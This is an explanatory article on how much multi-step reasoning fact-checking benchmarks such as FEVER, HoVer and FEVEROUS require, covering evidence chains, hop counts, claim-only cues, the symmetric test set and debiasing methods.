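# Multi-step reasoning in fact-checking benchmarks: FEVER and the datasets that annotate evidence chains

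## What does a fact-checking benchmark ask of a model, and what counts as a reasoning step?

Automated fact-checking is a branch of natural language processing in which a system judges whether written sources support a statement. A professional journalist can take several hours or days to check one statement by hand, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). To compare systems, researchers build benchmarks, which are collections of statements that people have already labelled with the right answer. The best known is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), which has 185,445 statements to check against Wikipedia. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) describe how they made it.

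A statement may depend on a single fact or on several that must be combined. Researchers call combining them multi-hop reasoning, and they want a high benchmark score to indicate it. But people use the term for several different things, some of which involve hardly any reasoning.

### The task in three stages

The statement to check is the *claim*. FEVER's claims are synthetic, meaning that annotators wrote or altered them for the dataset instead of collecting claims made in public. Most systems check a claim in three stages, described in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020). First, document retrieval searches the encyclopedia for pages that may bear on the claim. Sentence selection then picks a few sentences from those pages. Finally, the system compares the claim with those sentences and gives a *verdict*: supported, refuted or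 not enough information.

Each stage can use only what the previous stage passed on. The first FEVER system, from Thorne and colleagues, selected five pages per claim and then five sentences from those pages, both times by the distinctive words they shared with the claim. In development tests, the five pages contained complete evidence for 55% of the claims that had annotated evidence, and the five sentences did for 44%. For the other 56%, the last stage lacked the complete annotated evidence, and better reasoning could not recover it.

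Annotators also marked the *gold evidence*, the sentences that justify each supported or refuted verdict. A group of these sentences that suffices on its own is an *evidence set*, and one claim can have several. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that the album "Telos" came from a band formed in New York City. One sentence names the band as Forevermore, another gives its origin as Indianapolis, and a third repeats the band's name in different words. The Indianapolis sentence refutes the claim when combined with either of the others, so there are two evidence sets, and a reader needs only one. A *joint score* is the share of claims for which a system returns both the right verdict and the complete required evidence.

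### Supported does not mean true

The verdict describes a relation between the claim and the evidence. Guo and colleagues define veracity in this work as "coherence with the evidence" because most systems trust their source. For the same reason, the labels supported and refuted are often preferred to true and false. Thorne and colleagues avoided true and false because Wikipedia is only one possible source, and its pages can disagree. Their system found one page that ranked Pakistan's economy 41st largest in the world and another that ranked it 42nd. A claim giving either rank could be supported or refuted depending on the page, regardless of the actual ranking.

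The correct verdict also depends on the annotators' instructions. Take the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a Wikipedia sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer. FEVER's guidance favoured "not enough information", since a person can hold two citizenships. For FEVEROUS, a later benchmark with evidence from Wikipedia's tables as well as its text, Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) told annotators to ask themselves whether the claim would have misled them, given the evidence. Under that rule, the verdict is "refuted". A model that had learned one convention would lose marks under the other, even though its reasoning was no worse.

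### A claim that takes two pages

Thorne and colleagues give one example of a claim that takes more than one fact to verify: "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." The first fact is in a sentence from the page on the 1992 Los Angeles riots, which gives their other name (the Rodney King riots) and their location, Los Angeles County. The second is in a sentence from the page on that county, which describes it as the most populous in the USA. Neither sentence is enough alone, because the riots and the population ranking appear in different sentences. The claim doesn't name the county, so a reader has to get it from the first sentence and then check that the second is about the same county.

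An *evidence chain* is an evidence set with a link of this kind, and a *hop*, in the basic sense, is one link in the chain.

The phrase "most populous county in the USA" occurs word for word in both the claim and the second sentence in this chain, so a search engine could find the county page straight from the claim. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020), in *HoVer*, a benchmark with longer chains, hold that an ideal multi-hop claim has at least one supporting document that a search on the claim's wording will not reliably find, because the clue to it is in another document. By that standard, the Rodney King claim is a poor test of search, but it is still a reasonable test of whether a system connects the two facts once it has them.

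### Four situations under one name

Suppose an encyclopedia has a page on Orla Venn, an invented composer, and another on the invented town of Tarrow.

In a hypothetical example, three sentences on Orla Venn's page each suffice to support the claim "Orla Venn wrote music." The first describes her as a composer, the fifth lists her operas and the ninth dates a symphony. Annotators who mark all three have recorded three evidence sets, but the verdict still takes one inference. Real claims can have many more supporting sentences. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert annotator on FEVER added 34 sentences as evidence, most of them film credits.

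The claim "Orla Venn grew up in Tarrow, and Tarrow has a cathedral" is a conjunction. The evidence is one sentence from Venn's page and one from Tarrow's, and two people could each check one half without speaking to each other. A false conjunction can be even easier to check, because the FEVEROUS rules (Aly et al.) require annotators to find evidence for every part of a supported claim but against only one part of a refuted claim. If Venn grew up somewhere else, annotators don't need to check whether Tarrow has a cathedral.

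If the claim is reworded as "Orla Venn grew up in a town with a cathedral", the evidence is the same two sentences, but the two people can no longer work separately, because whoever has the second half does not know which town to look up. The claim is now a chain, since one fact identifies the entity in the next. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) made chain claims this way in *FactKG*, by taking conjunctions and replacing a named entity with its type, such as "a company". Their evidence comes from a knowledge graph, a database in which each fact consists of two things and the relation between them. One example is the claim that a company in Papenburg built the cruise ship AIDAstella. To check it, a system has to connect the ship to Papenburg through the shipbuilder Meyer Werft, which the claim does not name.

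Finally, the claim "Orla Venn lived past seventy" can be checked against a single sentence that gives Venn's dates as 1838–1911. The model doesn't need to follow a link, only to subtract the years and compare the result with seventy. FEVER's guidelines contain a similar case, "India borders 6 countries", which an annotator can verify by counting the neighbours in one sentence. Models can fail at this sort of inference. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, gave a specialised checker with seven billion parameters the claim that water boils at 100C and a document with the figure 212F. It rejected the claim. A model about a seventh of the size, trained to write out its reasoning first, accepted the claim, although its reasoning also equated 100C with 100F. This is only one example, but more evidence would not have helped the larger model.

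| Invented claim | Relevant sentences | Pages | What a checker must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orla Venn wrote music. | 3 | 1 | One match, from any of the sentences |
| Orla Venn grew up in Tarrow, and Tarrow has a cathedral. | 2 | 2 | Two matches, in any order |
| Orla Venn grew up in a town with a cathedral. | 2 | 2 | Two matches, joined by the name of the town |
| Orla Venn lived past seventy. | 1 | 1 | A subtraction, then a comparison |

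A single claim can require more than one kind of step. To check "Colin Firth is a Gemini", another example from FEVER's guidelines, a model needs his birth date from one page and the dates of the star sign from another. The claim names both Firth and Gemini, so neither page is hard to find, but the model still has to compare the dates to reach a verdict.

### Why counting does not measure depth

*Reasoning depth* is the number of inferences a checker must make to reach the verdict. The number of evidence sentences is a poor measure of it, because in the table the easiest claim has the most sentences and a claim that takes two operations has the fewest. The number of pages is no better, because the conjunction and the chain have identical evidence.

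In samples of 400 claims each, Alt and colleagues found that FEVER claims had on average 2.1 evidence sets of about 1.4 sentences each, while HoVer claims had one set of 2.8 sentences. Both benchmarks therefore have roughly three marked sentences per claim, but a checker needs all of them in HoVer, whereas most of those in FEVER are alternatives to one another.

The word "hop" has the same problem, since its unit changes from one source to the next. Jiang and colleagues count supporting documents. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), a study of question answering, also counts distinct documents, regardless of how much a model extracts from each. *FactCG* (2025) counts the connected facts in the claim itself. Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues (2020) introduced PolitiHop, a benchmark of real political claims, in *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims*. They use "hop" both for the links between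 evidence sentences and for the layers in one of the neural networks they tested, where each layer lets sentences exchange information once. The standard version of that network has three such layers, so it performs "three-hop reasoning" on every claim, including those that one sentence is enough to check.

Both Tarrow claims have two hops, whether we count documents or connected facts, although only one of them is a chain. So a hop count means little without its unit, and even with the unit it mostly measures how widely the evidence is spread. Aly and colleagues got a bit closer to capturing the reasoning by having annotators name the main challenge in each claim, with separate categories for multi-hop and numerical reasoning. Their multi-hop category still covers any claim with evidence from two or more sections or articles, including conjunctions.

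### Models that take one sentence at a time

The difference between a conjunction and a chain matters most for a *single-inference-step model*, which judges each piece of evidence against the claim separately and then pools the results. Ostrowski and colleagues built theirs on BERT, an early language model. For each evidence sentence, the model reads only that sentence, the claim and the speaker's name, then computes a probability for each verdict and a weight for how much the sentence matters. The final verdict comes from the weighted sum of these probabilities.

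Such a model can handle "Orla Venn wrote music" by putting nearly all the weight on one good sentence. It can handle a claim about Venn's age if it can subtract, because it receives the dates and the claim together. It can mostly handle conjunctions too, but a weighted sum does not check that every part of the claim has evidence, so two strong sentences about Venn's childhood might make up for the lack of any about a cathedral.

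A model that scores each evidence sentence separately and adds the scores cannot reason through a chain as intended. In the Rodney King example, the riots sentence looks supportive because it names the riots and a county, and the county sentence looks supportive because it repeats the claim's own phrase. The model adds the two scores and correctly returns "supported". If the first sentence instead placed the riots in San Diego County, the county sentence would get exactly the same score, because the model scores it without the riots sentence and never compares the two county names. Unless the model had learned the population ranking in training, it might well return "supported" again.

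In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) called this disconnected reasoning and measured it in question answering. One of their example questions is which country gained independence when the Cold War started. A model can answer India by finding the only sentence with a country's date of independence, without comparing that date with the start of the Cold War. They estimated that only 17.5 of the 71.9 points scored on the HotpotQA benchmark by XLNet, a strong model at the time, came from connecting facts. Evidently, a model can score well by combining separate judgements if only one sentence in the text looks like an answer.

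Current language models process the claim and all the evidence at once, so their design allows but does not require them to make the connection.

### Surface cues and other ways round

A *surface cue* is a feature that predicts the label without the intended reasoning. It may be a negation word, a name that appears in both claim and evidence, or a trace of how an annotator edited the claim. Jiang and colleagues point to earlier work in which most claims with a negation word were labeled refuted, so a model could predict that label from the word "not" without reading any evidence. Researchers test for this with a *claim-only model*, which receives no evidence. A model may also predict support because the claim and evidence have similar wording, an error Rao and Callison-Burch call lexical overlap bias. It was their small model's most common error on general claims, at 5.3% of all examples.

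*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), also on question answering, lists three ways a model can reach an answer without following the annotated chain: it can recall the answer from training, use evidence that the annotators did not mark, or follow a surface cue. The paper therefore distinguishes two senses in which a piece of evidence can be necessary. It is conceptually necessary if the text left after deleting it no longer contains a sufficient path to the answer. It is behaviourally necessary for a particular model if that model answers correctly with it and fails without it. If the riots sentence and the county sentence are the only text available, the county sentence is conceptually necessary. It is probably not behaviourally necessary for a large language model today, because the population rank of Los Angeles County is the sort of fact that such a model picks up in training.

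## How much multi-step reasoning does FEVER require?

About five in six of the FEVER claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes need only one sentence of evidence. The rest require combining several sentences, often from two pages. These proportions result from how annotators wrote and labelled the claims.

### How annotators wrote the claims

Thorne and colleagues sampled sentences from the introductions of around 50,000 Wikipedia pages, consisting of 5,000 of the most visited pages and the pages they link to. An annotator received one at random and wrote claims from it, each giving a single piece of information about the subject of the page. The information could be as complex as the annotator liked, but the claims average only 9.4 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), which rarely leaves room for a second condition.

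Along with the source sentence, annotators got a *dictionary*, which listed the terms hyperlinked in that sentence and the first sentence of each linked page. This let them write claims that did more than paraphrase the source sentence, without freely using general knowledge, which would have produced claims that could not be checked against Wikipedia. For example, one source sentence lists India's neighbours, and its dictionary includes the opening of the page on China, which in 2017 described China as the world's most populous country. An annotator combined the two to write that India shares a land border with the world's most populous country.

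The dictionary made two-page claims possible, but it covers only pages one link away from the starting page, so it gives annotators no material for a chain of three pages. Annotators could also ignore it. One claim from the same source sentence is that India lies between Pakistan and Burma. This takes some reasoning, because the sentence only places Pakistan to the west and Burma to the east, but it contains both facts.

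The annotators then altered each claim in up to six ways, called mutations. The guidelines illustrate them with the claim that Barack Obama toured the UK.

| Mutation | Altered claim | What a checker now needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. | The same fact |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. | The same fact |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. | A different fact |
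| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. | A different fact |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. | A more detailed fact |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. | The same fact, plus the UK's membership of the EU at the time |

Only the last of these adds a link. The others change the wording or the fact, but a checker still needs just one.

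### How annotators labelled them

In a separate labelling task, labellers knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. They saw the introduction of that page and of every page it linked to. They could add other pages by hand, but were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. If one sentence settled the claim, they were supposed to record only that sentence. Otherwise, they added as little as they needed from other sentences to settle it.

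These rules keep unnecessary sentences out of the evidence sets. They probably also filter out some of the harder claims, since a claim that needed a long search could easily end up labelled "not enough information". After the first FEVER competition, volunteers rechecked 618 claims that systems had got wrong. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that 87 of the claims labelled "not enough information" should have been labelled supported or refuted. That rate does not apply to the whole dataset, because the volunteers mostly saw claims that many systems had got wrong.

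The labels are otherwise fairly consistent. Five annotators labelled each of 7,506 claims, and their agreement was 0.684 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Thorne and colleagues also had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia, without a time limit, for evidence on 1% of the data. Judged against the experts' evidence, 95.42% of the sentences marked by ordinary annotators were correct, but those annotators had found only 72.36% of the relevant sentences. Most of the worst shortfalls were on claims for which dozens of sentences would each serve equally well as evidence, so the low figure does not mean that over a quarter of the evidence chains are incomplete.

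Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure on the Chinese Wikipedia for *CFEVER*, using linked pages and the same six mutations, and produced 30,012 claims. Between 87% and 89% of the claims with evidence need only one page, almost exactly as in FEVER, although the language, topics and annotators were different. The procedure itself therefore probably keeps the claims shallow. Even their example of a two-page claim, that Nick Berg went to the Middle East in 2004 to look for business, is not very demanding. One page describes his trip to Iraq, and the other is needed only to establish that Iraq is in the Middle East.

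### Which claims the percentages count

Three percentages from the original FEVER paper are cited repeatedly, often in altered form. Annotators considered more than one sentence appropriate evidence for 31.75% of claims. Checking a claim requires combining several sentences in 16.82% of cases, and in 12.15% the evidence comes from more than one page. The first figure is much higher than the second because it also includes claims for which any one of several sentences is enough.

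Later papers report the complements of these figures. Ostrowski and colleagues state that 83.2% of FEVER claims require one sentence, which is 100 minus 16.82, rounded. Jiang and colleagues state that more than 87% require a single article, which is 100 minus 12.15. *Natural Logic-guided Autoregressive Multi-hop Document Retrieval for Fact Verification* (Aly and Vlachos, 2022) gives 87% as the share that needs a single sentence, but this looks like the single-article figure.

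Thorne and colleagues do not say whether the percentages are shares of all 185,445 claims or only of the supported and refuted ones. The difference matters because 48,971 claims, or 26%, are labeled "not enough information" and have no marked evidence. If the 16.82% were a share of all claims, the other 83.18% would include these, and claims needing several sentences would make up 23% of those with evidence.

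Counts from the development set favour the narrower reading, that the original percentages are shares of supported and refuted claims only. The set contains 19,998 claims released for tuning systems, of which 13,332 are supported or refuted. *Answering while Summarizing* (2019) reports that 27.3% of the supported and refuted claims have more than one evidence sentence. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Fact Verification with Kernel Graph Attention Network*, count 1,960 claims that require more than one piece of evidence, or 14.7% of the supported and refuted claims. Both figures are a little below the original percentages. If the original percentages were shares of all claims, we would expect about 43% and 23% here.

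Xiong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval*, used about 20,000 FEVER claims that they describe as verifiable only with multiple documents. That is almost exactly 12.15% of all the claims in the training and development sets, which would favour reading the original percentages as shares of all claims. But it is also close to 16.82% of the supported and refuted claims, so they may have selected claims by the number of evidence sentences instead of pages. On balance, the original percentages most likely refer to supported and refuted claims, in which case the complements are correct for those claims.

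The estimate depends at least as much on what "require" means as on the denominator. *Topic-Aware Evidence Reasoning and Stance-Aware Aggregation for Fact Verification* (2021) classes a claim as multi-hop if it requires more than one piece of gold evidence, and counts 3,650 such claims in the development set, or 27.4%. This is almost the same as the share with more than one *marked* sentence, so the count appears to include claims that have several marked sentences but need only one of them. Malon (2019), in *Team Papelo*, used a much stricter test and looked for claims with no single-sentence evidence set. The first half of the development set had only 623, or about 9% of the supported and refuted claims if that half has the usual balance of labels. Malon also thought that less evidence should have been enough for many of the 623.

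| Kind of claim | Original paper | Development set |
|---|---|---|
| More than one sentence marked | 31.75% | 27.4% (*Topic-Aware Evidence Reasoning and Stance-Aware Aggregation for Fact Verification*) |
| Several sentences to combine | 16.82% | 14.7% (Liu and colleagues) |
| No single sentence suffices | Not given | About 9% (Malon, first half only) |
| Evidence from several pages | 12.15% | Not given |

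The second and third rows should be the same. They may differ because some claims have both a two-sentence evidence set and a single-sentence alternative, and these claims count towards only one of the rows.

Because the annotation is incomplete, the true share of claims that need more than one sentence could be higher or lower than the annotated share. Volunteers who rechecked claims after the competition found 308 new evidence sets for supported and refuted claims, and 280 of these were single sentences, which can only reduce the number of claims that need a combination. But when Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples, the typical mistake was a correct label with insufficient evidence, and some of those claims presumably need a second sentence that annotators didn't mark. A fair estimate is that 9% to 17% of supported and refuted claims need more than one sentence.

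Even that range includes conjunctions as well as evidence chains. Liu and colleagues give the example "Al Jardine is an American rhythm guitarist." One sentence on Jardine's page describes him as an American musician, and the next mentions the rhythm guitar. A checker has to work out who "he" is in the second sentence, but can otherwise verify the two halves separately.

### What held back the first systems

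The original system labelled 50.91% of test claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to return complete evidence. A system that always answered "not enough information" would score higher on the second measure, at 33.3%, because a third of the test claims have that label and need no evidence.

Thorne and colleagues looked for the weak stage by replacing parts of the system with the annotators' own answers. The last stage labelled 80.8% of development claims correctly when it was given the gold sentences, compared with 52.1% when it used what the earlier stages had found. They concluded that the hardest part was selecting the sentences that contain the evidence. This is fair if "selecting" covers the whole search, because the system lost far more evidence in searching for pages than in choosing sentences within them. Thorne and colleagues also checked 961 of the system's errors by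 hand. The system had found no correct evidence in 58% of them, and had found suitable evidence but misjudged it in 14%.

These results are for 2018 software, and the best system in that year's competition already reached a joint score of 64.21%. Researchers still use FEVER claims to separate search failures from judgement failures. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) does this with a nine-billion-parameter language model.

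The competition also suggests that the joint score depended little on combining evidence. Malon entered Papelo, a system that judged each sentence separately. Its verdict was "supported" if any sentence supported the claim, "refuted" if none did but at least one refuted it, and "not enough information" otherwise. Malon removed every claim with a multi-sentence evidence set from the training data and chose not to develop a method for such claims. Papelo came fourth out of 23 teams, with a joint score of 57.36%.

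The lack of such a method cannot have lowered its score much. In the half of the development set that Malon examined, a perfect system without one would still get about 94% of claims right, evidence included. That is about thirty points above the winning score, so teams had far more to gain from improving search and the judgement of single sentences than from connecting facts. When Malon gave the same model five sentences at once, its joint score on the development set fell slightly, from 56.2% to 55.5%.

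### What FEVER was built for

FEVER's limited use of multi-step reasoning was partly a reasonable trade-off for size. When Thorne and colleagues began, the datasets for checking claims against text had a few hundred claims, far too few to train the neural networks of the time. One of the models they tested was unstable with fewer than 6,000 training examples. FEVER supplied about 145,000, along with marked evidence sentences and 5.4 million pages to search. A procedure that produced long evidence chains would have taken much more time per claim and probably led to more disagreement about the labels.

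Finding one sentence among millions of pages is also difficult, particularly when the claim is false. The claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" can be refuted with a sentence that describes Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island. That sentence does not mention Fiji, so a search for Fiji's islands would miss it.

Some of the two-page claims require a chain of reasoning, in which one page leads to the other. Bekoulis and colleagues quote "Claire Danes is wedded to an actor from England." Danes's page names her husband, Hugh Dancy, and Dancy's page gives his nationality. The claim names only Danes, so a checker has to read her page to learn that it needs Dancy's. Aly and Vlachos give a harder case, the claim that an Iraqi comedian born in 1973 hosted the 66th Primetime Emmy Awards. The host was Seth Meyers, an American born in 1973, so searching for "Iraqi comedian" leads to the wrong people.

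A system that retrieves only one sentence of a two-sentence evidence set gets no credit under the joint score. FEVER therefore tests whether a system can find linked evidence, but only on a small part of the data.

### What an average hides

Suppose a share *m* of the claims needs several sentences, and a system scores *x* on those and *s* on the others. Its overall score is (1 − *m*) × *s* + *m* × *x*. With FEVER's 16.8%, a system that gets 95% of the single-sentence claims and 50% of the rest has an overall score of

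0.832 × 95% + 0.168 × 50% = 79.0% + 8.4% = 87.4%.

A system that scored 87.4% on both groups would have the same total, so the total does not distinguish the two systems. Raising accuracy on the weaker group from 50% to 60% adds 1.7 points to the total, about as much as getting two more of every hundred single-sentence claims right.

Claims that require combining several sentences make up an even smaller share of the official test set, about 11%, because a third of its claims are labelled "not enough information". If the system also gets 95% of the "not enough information" claims right, its overall score rises to 90%. It would still score 84% if it failed every claim that requires combining sentences.

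Aly and Vlachos compared search methods by recall, the share of the required evidence found in the first five pages each method returned. GENRE, a model that generates page titles from the claim, had a recall of 89.2% on FEVER as a whole but 19.1% on claims that need evidence from two pages. Their own method, which searches again after reading sentences from the first round, reached 95.6% and 70.5%. The overall figure therefore rose by only six points, although recall on the two-page claims rose by 51. Xiong and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on claims that need several pages. Aly and Vlachos preferred to report both figures because nobody knows in advance which claims need a second page.

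Results for the verdict alone are more complicated. Liu and colleagues tested a network that passes information between evidence sentences before giving a verdict, and split its results on the supported and refuted claims in the development set.

| Claims | Right verdict | Right verdict and complete evidence | Same joint score, with gold evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece of evidence (11,372) | 80.3% | 78.1% | 82.6% |
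| Several pieces of evidence (1,960) | 65.9% | 39.2% | 85.2% |

The network scores 72.4% over both groups combined, but 39 points lower on the claims with several pieces of evidence than on the others. When it is given the gold evidence, it does slightly better on the claims with several pieces. So, at least for this network, these claims were hard because it had to find all the evidence, not because it had to judge it.

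That does not establish that the network connected the facts. When it had to find the evidence itself, it gave the right verdict on 65.9% of the multi-evidence claims, but it gave the right verdict and found a complete evidence set on only 39.2%. It was therefore right on more than a quarter of the claims without a complete set. In some cases it may have found other evidence that the annotators missed, or needed only one of the marked sentences, as Malon suspected. In others, it may have relied on the wording of the claim.

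## Can a model do well on FEVER without using the evidence?

A model can do fairly well on FEVER without using the evidence. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims alone, and it gave the right verdict on 61.7% of FEVER's development claims. Guessing would get 33.3%, because the three verdicts are equally common in that set. Of two systems that searched Wikipedia for evidence, the original FEVER system got 52.1% and NSMN, which won the 2018 competition, got 69.7%.

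### What the wording gives away

To find the cues, Schuster and colleagues ranked two-word phrases in the training claims by how strongly they go with each verdict. Their measure, local mutual information, is

LMI(*w*, *l*) = p(*w*, *l*) × log [ p(*l* | *w*) / p(*l*) ]

Here p(*l* | *w*) is the share of a phrase's occurrences that are in claims with verdict *l*, and p(*l*) is the same share for all phrases together. If the two are equal, the phrase doesn't help predict the verdict, and the logarithm is zero. The first factor, p(*w*, *l*), is how often the phrase and the verdict occur together, and it ranks rare phrases lower. Without it, any phrase that occurred only once, in a refuted claim, would look like a perfect predictor.

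The top phrase for refuted claims is "did not". In the training set, 83% of its occurrences are in refuted claims, although only about a fifth of the training claims are refuted. "Yet to" is a better predictor, at 90%, but has about half the score because it is less common. "Refused to", "failed to" and "only ever" are also in the top ten. These phrases come from the way annotators altered the claims, since negating a fact from Wikipedia usually makes it false.

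The same phrases help predict the label on the development set, where 90% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims. Schuster and colleagues estimate that phrases of this kind could reveal the label of 34.3% of the refuted claims there, 32.8% of the supported ones and 16.2% of those labelled "not enough information". A model that got all of these right and guessed the others would score about 52%.

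BERT might also have learned some of the answers in training, since its training text included Wikipedia. To separate the effect of world knowledge from that of wording, Schuster and colleagues used InferSent, an older network that starts from a numerical vector for each word. The claim-only model scored 57.3% with GloVe vectors, which reflect how people use words across a large body of text, and 54.1% with random vectors, which contain no such information. They concluded that world knowledge was not the main reason for the high scores. This is convincing for InferSent, but BERT scored 4.4 points higher than InferSent with GloVe vectors, and the experiment doesn't show whether that gain came from better use of wording or from facts learned in training.

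### The symmetric test set

A high claim-only score does not prove that a model ignores the evidence when it has some. To test whether a model does, Schuster and colleagues built the *symmetric test set*, in which the wording of the claim alone does not help predict the label.

One example starts with the FEVER claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers, which is refuted by evidence that he played for them for 13 seasons. The researchers then reversed the facts to create a second refuted pair. The new claim is that Johnson played for the Lakers, and the invented evidence is that he played only for the Giants. Swapping the evidence between the two claims changes both verdicts to "supported".

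| | Evidence: 13 seasons for the Lakers | Evidence: only ever for the Giants |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: did not play for the Lakers | Refuted (original pair) | Supported |
| Claim: played for the Lakers | Supported | Refuted (written pair) |

Each row of the table pairs one claim with two pieces of evidence, one that supports it and one that refutes it. Every word in the claim, including "did not", therefore appears equally often with "supported" and "refuted". The same is true of the words in the evidence, because each piece of evidence has its own column with one verdict of each kind. A claim-only model must give the same answer for both cells in a row, so it gets exactly one right. Memorized facts don't help either, because a model that relies on the memorized fact that Johnson was a Laker gets only the first column right.

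The full set has 239 of these groups, or 956 pairs. Two people checked 285 of the pairs and agreed with the labels 94% of the time. Schuster and colleagues tested three models that do receive evidence, all trained on FEVER. NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on the generated pairs. BERT's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, and that of ESIM, an older network for comparing two sentences, fell from 80.8% to 55.9%.

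The models probably used the evidence more than a comparison of these scores with the 50% of a coin toss suggests. The researchers chose only original pairs that NSMN had got right. If the generated pairs are the three new ones in each group, a model that got the original right but ignored the evidence would score one in three. It would wrongly repeat its first answer when only the evidence changed, and it would get one of the two pairs with the new claim right. A score of 58% is well above that, although still far below the same models' scores on FEVER.

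### Training against the cues

The first remedy was to reweight the training data. Schuster and colleagues give each training claim an extra weight α, which is zero or more, and define the bias of a phrase towards a verdict as

bias = (sum of 1 + α over claims with both the phrase and the verdict) / (sum of 1 + α over all claims with the phrase)

They then choose weights that reduce each phrase's largest bias, with a penalty on large weights. Suppose 100 claims contain "did not" and 83 of them are refuted. To bring the refuted share down to a third, each of the other 17 would have to count almost ten times as much as a refuted claim. In the real data, the method cut the refuted share for "did not" from 83% to 35%.

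BERT gained 3.3 points on the generated pairs and lost 1.6 on ordinary claims. ESIM gained 3.4 and lost 4.8. Some loss is expected because the cues also work on FEVER's development set, so a model that stops using them loses the accuracy they added.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained a claim-only model alongside the main one. Their *product of experts* method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each verdict during training. When the claim-only model is confident and right, the product is also right, so the main model learns little from that claim. It learns mostly from claims whose wording is unhelpful or misleading. The researchers discard the claim-only model after training. Their other method, *debiased focal loss*, directly reduces the weight of claims that the claim-only model gets right.

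| Training method for BERT | FEVER development set | Symmetric test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| Reweighting (Schuster and colleagues) | 84.6% | 61.6% |
| Debiased focal loss | 83.1% | 64.0% |
| Product of experts | 86.5% | 66.3% |

Product of experts did best and cost nothing on the development set, but it closed only about a third of the gap.

A more direct approach is to train on symmetric data. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, used about 700 examples from a second version of the set. This version seems easier, since BERT scored 74.8% on it before any further training, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table. Further training on the 700 examples raised BERT's score to 87.1% but cut its accuracy on FEVER from 86.9% to 78.8%. The examples have only two of FEVER's three verdicts, which partly explains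 the loss. With a penalty during training for changing the parameters that matter most for FEVER, BERT scored 85.1% on the symmetric data and 82.2% on FEVER.

Mixing the 700 examples into the ordinary training data was enough for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. Its symmetric score rose from 78.3% to 87.0%, and its FEVER score did not change. A few hundred balanced examples can evidently make a large difference, though some of the gain may come from learning the style of the test.

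Reweighting and the two claim-only methods work only against cues that researchers already know about. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) instead train a small model, which tends to pick up whatever cues there are, and use its errors to guide the main model. They tested this on the related task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On examples where similar wording is misleading, BERT's accuracy rose from 27% to 56%.

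### Claims made in public

FEVER's claims are synthetic, so natural claims might not contain such cues. Thorne and Vlachos compared FEVER with two datasets of natural claims, MultiFC and LIAR-PLUS. They trained RoBERTa on the claims alone and then on the claims with each dataset's accompanying text.

| Dataset | Claim only | Claim and second text |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| FEVER, supported and refuted claims only | 79.1% | 92.2% |
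| MultiFC | 46.0% | 44.8% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 28.7% | 20.5% |
| LIAR-PLUS, true or false only | 72.6% | 70.5% |

On FEVER, the evidence adds 27 points, so models clearly benefit from it. On the other two datasets, RoBERTa did better without the second text. Thorne and Vlachos point out that this text is not evidence for a verdict, so the result doesn't mean that evidence is useless for checking real claims. RoBERTa's performance without it does show that the wording of a natural claim can help predict its label, which they attribute to political viewpoints in the data. They consider FEVER's cues the more serious problem because those come only from annotators' habits.

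Synthetic claims can be less predictable than this. On FEVEROUS, Aly and colleagues' claim-only model scored 58%, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common verdict.

### Attacks that require several facts

The symmetric test set cannot show whether a model can combine evidence from several sentences. It covers only claims with single-sentence evidence (Schmaltz and Beam, 2020, *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification*), so a model that can't do this could still get full marks. Some of its groups of four claim-evidence pairs require hardly any reasoning. In one, the claim and the evidence each describe the actor Tim Roth as either English or American, so a model could get all four pairs right by checking whether the two nationalities match.

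The second FEVER competition, in 2019, did include claims that require several facts. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, describe its three phases: "builders" submitted systems, "breakers" wrote claims to defeat them, and "fixers" tried to repair the damage. The organisers rated each breaker by *potency*:

potency = share of the claims that are correct × average over systems of (1 − joint score)

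A correct claim is grammatical, has the right label and follows FEVER's guidelines. Potency is scaled by the share of a breaker's claims that are correct, which stops breakers from scoring well with invalid ones. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues tried automatic paraphrasing, and systems failed on 65.6% of the paraphrases. But only 34% of the paraphrases were correct, so the potency was 22.3%. Systems are measured by *resilience*, their joint score on the breakers' claims, with more weight on breakers whose claims are more often correct.

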